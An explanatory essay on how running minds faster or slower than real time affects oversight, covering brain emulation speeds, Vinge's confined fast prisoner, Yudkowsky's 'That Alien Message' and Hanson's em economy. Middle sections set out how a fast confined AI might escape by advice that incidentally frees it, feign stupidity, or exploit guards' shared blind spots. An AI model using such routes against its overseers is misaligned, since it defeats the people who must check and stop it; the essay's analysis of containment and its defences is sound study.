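# Running minds faster or slower than real time, and what it changes for oversight

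## What it means to run a mind faster or slower

The speed of a mind is the amount of thinking it does in a given stretch of ordinary time. Human brains all work at much the same speed, and nobody knows how to change it by more than a little. If a mind existed as a program on a computer, whoever controlled the computer could run it faster or slower, or pause it and resume it later. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have discussed this possibility for decades, mostly because of what a very fast mind might achieve. It also matters for safety, because someone who has to check what a powerful AI system is doing, and stop it if it does something harmful, would like to have plenty of time to think while the system has little. Adjusting speed seems to offer a way to arrange this, though how much it would help depends on whose speed changes and on what the rest of the world is doing in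 the meantime.

### Why a program's speed can change

The clearest example is a brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to think and act as that person would. The video script *how to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* explains emulation using game consoles. A program on a laptop can reproduce a handheld console's behaviour so exactly that it can run the console's games. Many of these emulators have a fast-forward key, which speeds up the game without otherwise changing it.

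Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how one might do this with a brain. Technicians would scan its structure in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves essentially like the original, "possibly with a speed difference". In their usage, a mere simulation matches the outward results but not the inner workings. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

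The freedom to choose a speed comes from the form of the program. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation the model has a state *x*(*t*), and a rule *f* produces the next state from the present one and the input *I*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

Here *t* counts steps, and the rule doesn't specify how long each step must take to compute. Suppose each step represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. A computer that calculates 10,000 steps a second then runs the emulation at the speed of a living brain. At 100,000 steps a second the emulation thinks ten times as fast, and at 1,000 it thinks a tenth as fast. Given the same inputs, it has the same thoughts in the same order at each speed. A living brain's speed can't be set this way because its steps are physical events, such as ions crossing membranes and signals travelling along nerve fibres at about 100 metres a second. AI systems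 that don't copy a brain can also run at different speeds, and companies already sell some language models at more than one speed.

Hardware limits how fast an emulation can run. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if computing power were scarce, early emulations would run slower than brains and would have trouble dealing with the world in real time. For faster emulations, signal delay limits how far apart the computer's parts can be. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain on fast fibres, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a computer running an emulation at human speed can be up to 300 kilometres apart. The limit falls to 300 metres at a thousand times human speed and 30 centimetres at a million times.

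Human emulations are still a long way off. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, by the Google researchers Januszewski and Jain, presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Within days, enthusiasts were posting videos of simulated flies playing video games, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how long its signal takes. The largest piece of human brain mapped in that much detail is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They also estimate that hardware would limit speed, since a single top graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain of simplified neurons in real time but could hold only a fraction of the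 one to two terabytes of data involved. Emulations are still a good starting point for thinking about oversight, because "ten times as fast as a human" has an exact meaning for them.

### Clock time, subjective time and relative speed

*Clock time* is time as measured in the outside world. *Subjective time* is the amount of thinking a mind does, measured by how long a human brain would take to do it. The *speed factor*, *s*, is subjective time divided by clock time. A mind with a speed factor of 1 thinks at human speed, and a mind with a speed factor of 10 does ten subjective days of thinking each clock day.

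An *overseer* is a person, emulation or AI that checks another system and can stop or correct it. The *relative speed*, *r*, compares the two:

*r* = *s*(overseer) / *s*(system)

| Speed factor of the system | Subjective time in one clock day | Clock time for one subjective year | *r* for a human overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 hours | 10 years | 10 |
| 1 | 1 day | 1 year | 1 |
| 10 | 10 days | about 5 weeks | 0.1 |
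| 1,000 | about 2.7 years | about 9 hours | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,700 years | about 32 seconds | 0.000001 |

For an AI system that is not built like a brain, the speed factor is only a rough figure, and it varies from task to task. The same system may take a second to do work that would take a person an hour, and an hour to do something a person does at a glance. It makes more sense to ask how fast such a system is at a particular task, such as reading contracts, than how fast it is in general.

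Subjective time measures work done, though the word "subjective" suggests experience. A program with no inner life could get through ten subjective days in a clock day. Even for minds that do feel, the amount of thinking may not match the length of an experience. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, distinguishes judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, the experience of time passing at a certain rate. Mogensen accepts that an emulation could conceivably pack many lifetimes into a few hours, but whether a pain would be worse for such a mind than for a slower one is a separate question. On one account that Mogensen finds attractive, time seems to pass slowly when one's thoughts run fast relative to outside events, and it is hard to see why a pain should be worse just because other thoughts are running quickly at the same time. These distinctions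 matter to the welfare of fast minds, but they don't affect whether an overseer can finish reading a log before a deadline.

### Speed as one form of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard account of how speed relates to other mental advantages, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best at jobs that divide into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually bring about the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they can ultimately achieve.

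Slowing down a mind may not make it safe if it thinks better than its overseers. It will have fewer thoughts per day, but their quality will not change. An overseer who cannot follow its reasoning in one day may well be unable to follow it in ten.

Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom illustrates pure speed with a falling teacup. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a cup that a friend drops would take hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (This is a little overstated, since a cup that falls one metre lands in just under half a second, or about 75 minutes at that speed.) The same mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times human speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. It might still be unable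 to save the cup, because thinking faster does not make an ordinary arm move faster.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do, given ten times as long. This is correct as a claim about what the two machines can eventually work out, and it usefully corrects the idea that enough speed must turn into genius.

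The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time is exactly the ability to worry about. A community of AI scientists whose only advantage was thinking a million times faster than humans would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. The reply also quotes Bostrom's reasons for thinking such a speedup is physically possible, including that transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

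Both sides can be right, because they differ over whether the answer can wait. Davis's slow machine is as good as the fast one if it doesn't matter when the answer arrives. It is much worse if a competitor is working on the same problem, or if the answer is due by a fixed date. A doctor who works out the correct treatment a week after the patient's death has, in Davis's sense, done everything a faster doctor could do, but too late to help the patient. Oversight is usually similar, since deciding to stop a system does little good once the damage is done.

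Faster thinking speeds up a job only where thinking was the slow part. MIRI's reply acknowledges that if a scientific breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit an AI more than its thinking speed does, and humans would find its progress easier to monitor.

### Slowing the system or speeding up the overseer

Suppose an AI system and an overseer both run at factor 1. We can give the overseer a relative speed of 10 either by slowing the system to 0.1 or by running the overseer at 10.

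Speeding up the overseer or slowing down the system by a given factor has the same effect on how much the system can think during a review. A review that requires an amount *L* of the overseer's thinking takes *L*/*s*(overseer) of clock time. In that time the system does *L*/*r* of thinking, where *r* is the overseer's speed divided by the system's. When *r* is 10, the system does six minutes of thinking for each hour the overseer does.

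Now suppose that a rival company will launch a competing system in 30 days of clock time, whatever anyone else does.

| Arrangement | *r* | System's thinking before the launch | Overseer's thinking before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at human speed | 1 | 30 days | 30 days |
| System slowed tenfold | 10 | 3 days | 30 days |
| Overseer sped up tenfold | 10 | 30 days | 300 days |

Slowing the system gives the overseer no extra time before the rival's launch. If it would take 100 days of careful study to find out whether the system is safe, only the faster overseer would finish in time. Slowing also reduces output, since the system now does three days of useful work in the month instead of thirty. That loss will matter most to its owner when competition is fierce, which is also when the owner will be most tempted to turn the speed back up.

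Slowing the system does, however, have some advantages over speeding up its overseer. It makes the system slower relative to everyone, including the bank clerk who might notice an odd transfer and the police officer who takes the call. Speeding up one overseer leaves the clerk's speed relative to the system unchanged. No human can run at factor 10, so the fast overseer must be an emulation or another AI, and somebody has to make sure that this new mind is trustworthy. An ordinary human doing that would oversee it at a relative speed of 0.1. A fast overseer also still has to wait for slower people and processes. If it needs an answer from a person who takes a day to reply, it waits ten subjective days.

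### What copies can and cannot replace

A program can also be copied. If *N* copies of a mind each run at factor *s*, together they complete *N* × *s* subjective days of thinking per clock day. Ten copies at human speed and one copy at ten times human speed both complete ten subjective days per clock day.

Running a mind faster is not interchangeable with running more copies of it, because some thinking is serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before. At speed factor *s*, a serial task of length *L* takes *L*/*s* of clock time however many copies are available. If an overseer has to read a thousand unrelated records and each takes a subjective hour, ten copies at factor 1 finish in 100 clock hours, and so does one copy at factor 10. But if the job is a single chain of reasoning that takes 30 subjective days, the copy at factor 10 finishes in three clock days, while the ten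 copies at factor 1 need 30, and nine of them have nothing to do. Most real work has both serial and parallel parts, and the serial part sets a minimum time that adding copies cannot reduce. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law.

*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also lose time communicating. This suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task, except that, as the guide notes, groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single emulation would begin with little of that advantage, so if a reviewer has a blind spot for some kind of trick, ten fresh copies probably have it too.

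Copies are still useful because the limit on how many minds can run is much higher than the limit on how fast one mind can run. Ten copies may cost about the same as one mind running ten times faster, if cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, as the economist Robin Hanson assumes over a wide range of speeds.

The product *N* × *s* measures the amount of thinking done, but the value of the results is harder to predict. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew, and attributed the fall to the inability of any field to absorb everything its members produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, suggested that the easy experiments were done first and each later one was harder. These forum comments are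 weak evidence, but the two explanations would have different consequences. Difficulty absorbing other researchers' results would slow a crowd of copies but largely spare a single fast mind, while a shortage of easy problems would slow both.

Slow overseers can also do their thinking in advance. The guide's example is a theft of chewing gum from a Target store. The employee who steps in acts at ordinary human speed, and the company does no new thinking at that moment, but it may have spent months or years on the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. A human overseer could likewise decide ahead of time which actions by a fast system should lead to a shutdown, and leave the shutdown itself to a simple automatic device. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the system's possible actions the overseer foresaw.

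## A fast prisoner with slow guards: Vinge's argument of 1993

The best-known argument that speed alone can defeat oversight began as a reply to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) estimated that electronic hardware organised like a brain would think about a million times faster than a brain, mainly because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. A machine the size of a coffee mug, cooled by three tons of water a minute, would do a human engineer's year of design work every ten seconds.

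Drexler expected people to make such machines trustworthy, partly by building them from differently designed parts that check one another, and partly by using some AI systems to check others. The book also contains plans for confinement. The most detailed is for a sealed, thumb-sized laboratory where anyone could design and test microscopic machines, including ones that copy themselves. The laboratory would let out information but no objects, and would burn its contents if anything pierced the walls. After a public review of a design's safety, people could make it outside. Drexler thought this chance to "pause between design and release" would help avoid deadly surprises.

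Drexler designed these laboratories for machines with no intelligence. A report on a microscopic machine is safe to read because the machine did not write it, but an intelligent prisoner writes its own reports and can word them to influence the reader. Drexler warned in the notes to the book that a program able to pass as human in conversation could also scheme, perhaps to persuade people to give it more information and ability.

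Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He read Drexler as proposing that people could control superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, then examine and safely use their results. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical".

### The prisoner in the house

Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined at home, with only a limited data connection to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that, over years of subjective time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

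At a speed factor of a million, the prisoner experiences about 1.9 years for each minute of real time and about 2,700 years for each day, so Vinge's "period of years" passes in a few minutes. If a guard takes three minutes to read a page, the prisoner has almost six years to decide what to write next, and about 900 years pass for the prisoner during the guard's eight-hour shift.

The guards don't answer any sooner, though. If they take a minute over each reply, the prisoner gets 60 replies in an hour, no more than a con artist thinking at ordinary speed would get. The prisoner has more than a century to think about those 60 replies, but can't observe the guards any faster than they act.

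Vinge also expected such a mind to wear out, probably within "a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge suggests that a mind that never grows would start to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At this speed, that would happen on the second day. Guards could in theory ignore the prisoner for a month until it wore out, but then they would get nothing useful from it.

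### What has to be true for the prisoner to get out

The argument has four premises: the prisoner thinks much faster than the guards, the prisoner can give them advice, the guards act on that advice, and the prisoner wants to leave.

A change of speed directly affects only the first of these. If the guards slowed the prisoner to their own speed, the channel would be just as wide, the guards just as trusting and the prisoner just as eager to escape. The prisoner might still deceive them, since con artists succeed without thinking faster than their victims. But the prisoner would lose the years of preparation behind each message, and the first dangerous message would probably arrive much later.

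Speed has some indirect effect on whether the guards act, since guards with more time can study a proposal more carefully. But if the prisoner is a program, the guards can get that time by pausing it while they read, without changing anyone's speed. The prisoner then can't think between messages, however fast it runs. This isn't possible in Vinge's example, where the prisoner is a person confined to a house.

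Vinge's argument assumes that the machine wants to leave, which is easy to miss because he asks readers to imagine themselves in the house. Anyone would want to get out, but a machine might not. Vinge considers this possibility separately, when he discusses building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He objects that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. Drexler's notes give another reason to think a machine might want to leave, at least if it imitates people. To pass as human, it would have to plan and set goals as a human does.

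In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different version for the *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) left out the advice, so that the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape". This wording also covers an escape in which the prisoner finds a flaw in the walls and doesn't have to fool anybody. Speed is more useful here, because the search may need no replies from outside. If an expert at human speed would take ten years to find the flaw, the prisoner finds it in a little over five minutes, long before the guards could have found and repaired it. Speed doesn't help if the walls have no flaw within the prisoner's reach.

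### The fast dog

Vinge thought there were limits to what speed could do. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in less than nine hours. Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no, unless somebody first rewired the dog's mind.

Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast *weakly superhuman*. A *strongly superhuman* mind would differ from ours in more than speed, somewhat as ours differs from a dog's. Bostrom later drew much the same distinction between speed and quality superintelligence. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

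The argument is more modest than it first seems, because the prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman. The argument works if a human could think of the escape, given long enough. A human could probably work out how to talk their way past human guards, since people have done it within ordinary lifetimes, but might never find a hole in a very well-designed wall.

If the prisoner is strongly superhuman, the guards are like the dog, and extra time to study the prisoner's advice may not help them.

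### Humanity as the fast party

Vinge's prisoner sees very little of the outside world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a short story to argue that this ignorance would not protect the guards. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts the whole human race in the prisoner's place.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Astronomers notice stars changing in brightness, one each second, and people read the pattern of bright and dim as ones and zeros. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4.2 million bits. The bits form a single frame of something like a video, and the next frame arrives ten years later.

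In the meantime, scientists arrange the bits in a grid, and two theories of the grid survive. One treats it as a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. To catch theories that merely fit data already seen, the scientists show talented students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. The second frame fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision. By the fifth, the picture looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

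Thousands of years later, people realise that the senders are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the senders are not very bright, and that our universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computer. Humanity pretends to be stupid too. Through conversation it learns how the senders think, persuades them to connect it to a wider network, and gains the means to act in their world. The senders never suspect anything, and the whole process takes three days for them and half a billion years for humanity.

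If the senders' days are like ours, humanity thinks about 60 billion times faster than they do, and the ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second for them. For Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the guards, ten years pass in a little over five minutes of the guards' time. If the guards sent one half-megabyte image every five minutes, the prisoner would have about as long to study each one as the scientists in the story.

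Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but argues that the limit is far higher than people assume. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but about 270 halvings are enough to pick out one atom from all those in the observable universe. The first frame alone has more than four million bits, though many are redundant. People usually fall short of the limit because they haven't thought enough, and a fast mind has time to think more.

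The story illustrates this claim but cannot support it, because Yudkowsky gave the senders' universe a physics that the scientists could discover. Learning to persuade a guard from a little data may also be harder than learning physics that way. A few equations describe how objects move everywhere, but what persuades a particular guard depends on that guard's upbringing, job and mood, and there is almost nothing about these in a picture of a falling apple. Even Yudkowsky's humans need thousands of years of frames, and then a conversation, before they can manipulate the senders. A language model would have a much easier start, because its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing.

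Yudkowsky's humans also have advantages that Vinge's prisoner lacks. They are cleverer than the senders as well as faster, and they avoid burning out by raising new generations, with a hundred million people serving in turn on a crew of nine. The story is therefore weak evidence about speed alone. But a single prisoner could also pretend to be stupid, so guards who decide how careful to be by how clever the prisoner seems are relying on something the prisoner controls.

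### What careful guards could do

Vinge's argument makes it plausible that confinement fails when guards act on advice they have not understood, but it doesn't prove that confinement must fail. In the version with the advice, the prisoner may think for a thousand years, but it stays confined until a guard acts. Vinge gives no reason, beyond the amount of time available, to believe that advice that would free the prisoner exists and that the guards would follow it.

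The best defence of confinement is therefore that guards can accept only answers they can check. Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. A prisoner might need a very long time to discover which two prime numbers multiply to give a certain 300-digit number, but the guards can confirm the answer on a laptop at once. They can also ask for a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify step by step. These checks work equally well whether the prisoner thought for a week or for a thousand years. Drexler divided AI into *technical* systems, which deal with the physical world, and *social* systems, which deal with people. His division suggests that guards could also limit the prisoner to technical knowledge, since a machine that knows only engineering would struggle to charm them. Drexler admitted that the boundary would blur, because a technical system is most useful when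 it understands what people say and want.

Vinge's best answer is the word "incidentally". The advice really does help, and the prisoner's freedom is a side effect. Suppose the prisoner offers a program that runs a city's power grid more efficiently. The guards test it and it works, but they still don't know whether it does anything else. To find out, they would have to understand every part of it. That could take them longer than writing such a program themselves, and they kept the prisoner because they couldn't write one. A rival who skips this check gets a better power grid this year. Vinge used competition to argue against built-in rules, but it puts the same pressure on guards who insist on understanding a program before they use it.

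Adding guards helps less than one might expect. Drexler explained the value of redundancy with a bridge that hangs from cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. If the bridge needs five cables, one spare keeps it up for about ten years, and five spares keep it up for more than ten million. (A reader later found a problem with the arithmetic, but spare cables do multiply safety in roughly this way.) The calculation assumes that the cables break at random and independently, but a prisoner with 900 years per shift can look for one piece of advice that exploits a mistake all the guards are prone to.

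Drexler's remedy for shared faults was to use components of different designs, and guards could do something similar. They could add fast AI systems as checkers, which would also narrow the speed gap, provided the checkers don't side with the prisoner. They could also diversify the human guards, without needing anyone to think faster, by recruiting people with different training who gain nothing if somebody uses the advice, and having them read it separately.

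## A society of emulations running at many speeds: Hanson's account

Vinge assumed the speeds of his prisoner and guards, whereas the economist Robin Hanson works out the likely speeds of minds from what speed costs and what it is useful for. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a society in which brain emulations, or *ems*, do almost all the work, and ems and their employers buy speed. Employers train an em for a job and copy it as often as they like, so wages fall to near the cost of renting the hardware, and the economy doubles about once a month. A *kilo-em* runs at a thousand times human speed and a *milli-em* at a thousandth.

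### What faster thinking costs

A brain has many slow parts that all work at once, so a computer can run an emulation twice as fast by using about twice as many processors, each handling half as many neurons. This roughly doubles the cost. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that cost stays proportional to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and that percentage grows without limit as the emulation approaches the fastest possible speed, which might be a billion times human speed.

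The book's chapter *Scales* reaches the figure of a million in two ways. The first, like Drexler's estimate, compares the speeds of electronic and nerve signals. If signal delay is what limits speed, an electronic brain the size of a human one could run between one million and 300 million times faster. The second starts from a neuron's reaction time, which is at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster than that. If a program needed 10,000 switching steps to compute whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain.

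Nobody has written that program, and Hanson argues only that quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 steps. He also allows that energy and cooling prices could lower the speed at which cost stops being proportional to speed. A 2026 hardware estimate contradicts the claim that high speeds would be cheap.

As long as the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a given amount of thinking costs the same however fast the em runs. If an em overseer needed a year of study before a deadline, its employer could run it fast enough to finish in time, for no more than the year would have cost at human speed.

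### How slow an em should go

At very low speeds, the main cost is memory. An em has to store the contents of its mind, and storage costs the same however slowly the em thinks. Let *s* be the speed factor, *a* the yearly cost of processing at human speed, and *m* the yearly cost of memory. Then

yearly cost = *a* × *s* + *m*

The two parts are equal when *s* = *m*/*a*. The cost per subjective year is the total divided by *s*, or *a* + *m*/*s*.

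| Speed factor | Cost per clock year | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × *m*/*a* | 101*m* | 1.01*a* |
| 10 × *m*/*a* | 11*m* | 1.1*a* |
| *m*/*a* | 2*m* | 2*a* |
| 0.1 × *m*/*a* | 1.1*m* | 11*a* |
| 0.01 × *m*/*a* | 1.01*m* | 101*a* |

An em that slows from ten times *m*/*a* to *m*/*a* cuts its bill by about four fifths. A second tenfold slowdown cuts the remaining bill by less than half, and a third cuts it by only 8%. An em that stopped thinking would still have to pay *m*.

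To estimate this floor, Hanson asked the research group AI Impacts how much memory the brain uses and how much computing it does. He combined the two quantities with the relative prices of memory and processing, which he assumed would stay roughly the same because both prices had been falling at similar rates. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports the result, a slowest sensible speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. An em that had run at the middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year by now. Even the fastest speed in this range is far too slow for an em to do useful work for people.

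Slowing an em therefore saves its owner money on hardware over a huge range of speeds. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex, describes how a retired em could take advantage of this. If a year at human speed costs $100 and the em has saved $10, running at a thousandth of human speed would cost ten cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings would cover for ever. It would experience about a week every twenty years. Alexander doubts that it would last long, because faster minds would probably start a war and destroy its data centre before it had experienced more than a few minutes of retirement, leaving it no time to react.

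### What makes speed worth buying

Some of the demand for speed comes from the physical world, because anyone who steers a moving object has to react about as quickly as it moves. Human limbs swing in a fraction of a second, which is about as long as human reaction times. Smaller bodies move faster, so Hanson calculates that a kilo-em's natural robot body would be about a millimetre tall.

An employer would also want fast workers for a project that competes with rivals or would otherwise take much of the time the economy needs to double, unless something other than thinking holds the work up. An em whose job needs constant attention could run faster during its time off. If it slept a thousand times faster than it worked, a night's sleep would last about half a minute for its colleagues.

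Conversation is easiest between ems at similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster around a few standard values, each about eight times the one below. Ems who often talk to humans would run at near human speed. Alexander imagines a couple who have to part when one takes a job at 10,000 times human speed. The other works in a nightclub that runs at 100 times human speed and won't pay for more. A remark that takes the slower partner a minute to say would last an hour and forty minutes for the faster one.

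In a negotiation, the faster em can out-think the other side. Speed also helps when two tasks depend closely on each other, because one fast em can do both, while two ems would have to keep each other informed. The fast em will probably be less specialised and will lose some time switching between tasks. Hanson thinks this could still be worthwhile for a large, intricate program, which a single very fast em might write alone.

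### Why everyone would not run at top speed

If a given amount of thinking costs the same at any speed up to a million times human speed, why would any em run slower? Hanson's post *Henson On Ems* addresses one version of this question. Keith Henson had predicted that ems would run as fast as physically possible because quick thinking attracts potential partners. Hanson replied that ems don't reproduce through sex and might be unable to afford a speed that costs a million times more. That may explain why ems wouldn't buy speed to impress each other, but it doesn't explain why an employer would run them slowly, since an em that costs twice as much to run also does twice as much work.

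Distance is a better reason. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light makes the round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. By the same standard, ems at a million times human speed would have to be within 15 metres. Hanson would accept a delay of two subjective seconds, which extends the limit to 300 metres, and he estimates that about 28 million such ems could fit within that radius in a single layer. Each tenfold increase in speed divides the number of ems within range by a hundred. An em with 28 million others in range is unlikely to be lonely, but its job usually requires particular colleagues and customers, who may be on the other side of the city.

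Career length sets a lower limit on em speed, because skills soon go out of date in an economy that doubles every month. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson explained that an em at about 1,000 times human speed experiences roughly a century in one doubling (83 years if the doubling takes exactly a month). By then its mind is too inflexible to compete with younger ones. At a lower speed, its job would change before its career was over. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson puts the common speed of most ems within a factor of four of 1,000 and expects it to fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

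Competition could still push speeds too high, and Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures. Negotiation is one way this could happen, since each side has a reason to buy speed but the advantages cancel out once both have it. Sandberg (2018) observes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. But if only the ems sped up, say from 1,000 to 8,000 times human speed, none would gain on any other, while signals would take eight times as long to arrive in subjective time and humans would seem eight times slower.

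### Bosses who think faster than their staff

Managers spend much of their time negotiating and coordinating, so Hanson expects them to run faster than the people they manage, and the most senior managers to run fastest. In his extreme case, one very fast em fills the top thousand or more management posts of a large firm and owns a substantial share of the firm.

A fast boss can check work very thoroughly. Suppose the staff run at 1,000 and the boss at 8,000, one step up in Hanson's clusters. The boss has eight subjective hours for each of theirs, and could spend an hour reviewing every hour of work by eight subordinates. A boss at staff speed could do this for only one. The fast boss would cost as much as the eight subordinates together, doubling the wage bill. Eight inspectors at staff speed would cost the same, but a single boss sees all eight records and can notice when they contradict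 each other.

Meetings are harder to arrange because a boss at speed 8,000 can't talk naturally with staff at speed 1,000, so Hanson has the staff speed up temporarily. Short bursts might be cheap if the hardware can absorb some extra heat, while longer ones would mean moving the em to a faster machine. But during the meeting both sides run at the same speed, so a subordinate with something to hide has as long to prepare each answer as the boss has to think about it. The boss could keep the advantage by leaving the staff at their usual speed and exchanging messages. A commenter on Overcoming Bias compared conversation across a speed gap to tennis for the slower side and chess by mail for the faster.

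Hanson also expects the slower em in any meeting to be easier to read than the faster one. He doesn't explain why in detail, but an expression that crosses a subordinate's face for half a second would last four subjective seconds for a boss running eight times faster, giving the boss time to read it and choose an expression in return. Hanson's bosses may also demand direct access to the hardware that registers their subordinates' emotions, while hiding their own. That access comes from the boss's power over the staff, so a slow boss could demand it too.

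This is discouraging for humans who have to oversee faster minds, because the humans are the ones who are easy to read in any live exchange. Records can make up for some of this disadvantage. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or about every 0.3 seconds of clock time for a kilo-em, and suggests that courts could use old copies to find out what an em knew and intended. A human investigator could run such a copy at human speed and question it for as long as necessary. The original would keep running in the meantime, however, and a day of questioning would give it another 2.7 subjective years to act.

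### What ordinary people could follow

Hanson expects the whole era of ems to last only a year or two of clock time. At 1,000 times human speed, two years would contain 2,000 subjective years. Eleven months would pass for an em while a person slept for eight hours, and an em's four-year term of office would last about 35 hours of clock time. If a human took one minute to answer an em's question, the em would wait almost 17 subjective hours. If a legislature spent a month on a law, the problem it was responding to would be 83 years old for the ems.

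People could probably follow events in about as much detail as a history textbook gives. Someone who read one page a day for two years would need each page to cover 2.7 years of events. But they would be reading about what had already happened, so they would have little chance to influence events.

Humans would have their best opportunity at the beginning, because Hanson expects the first ems to run at close to human speed. Human lawmakers could then decide, for example, which copies ems must save and who may examine them. Later, people would have to hire ems to act for them. An agent running at human speed would be fairly easy for its clients to supervise, but it would be as far behind the rest of society as they were. An agent running at 1,000 times human speed could keep up with the other ems, but its clients would oversee it at a relative speed of 0.001.

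Hanson relies on property rights rather than human oversight to keep people safe. He expects humans to lose their wages but grow rich from investments in the em economy, and compares them to today's retirees, whom working people rarely rob or kill. Slow em retirees would share their interest in strong property rights. The comparison is reassuring only if the law stays stable for what the ems enforcing it would experience as many centuries. Human votes might not help much. Hanson thinks giving each em one vote would work badly and suggests weighting votes by speed. If that rule also applied to humans, a human's vote would count a thousandth as much as a kilo-em's.

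The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that the book contains "vanishingly little" about biological humans. Hanson treated this as a complaint about language and emphasis. But the omission is a large gap for anyone interested in oversight, because humans most need protection and Hanson considers their fate harder to predict than that of the ems.

### Disputes about the forecast

In his review, Alexander challenges little of Hanson's analysis of speed. As Hanson points out in *Alexander on Age of Em*, the two agree on most of what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. They disagree about how likely that is and how good it would be.

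Hanson thought ems would arrive long before other kinds of AI matched humans. He had informally asked AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in twenty years. They usually said 5 to 10% of the way, which implies that the full distance takes two to four centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and had not asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. He added that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology, giving the example of the Wright brothers, who took inspiration from birds but did not build an aeroplane that flapped its wings.

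So far the evidence favors Alexander's side. AI has advanced much faster than Hanson's informal survey implied, and nobody has emulated even a fly. Much of Hanson's reasoning about the demand for speed still applies to AI, because any software can gain from speed in a race or a negotiation, and signal delay affects all fast software. His rule about cost is less certain to apply, because it depends on how much of a brain's work happens in parallel, and a typical language model writes its text one piece at a time.

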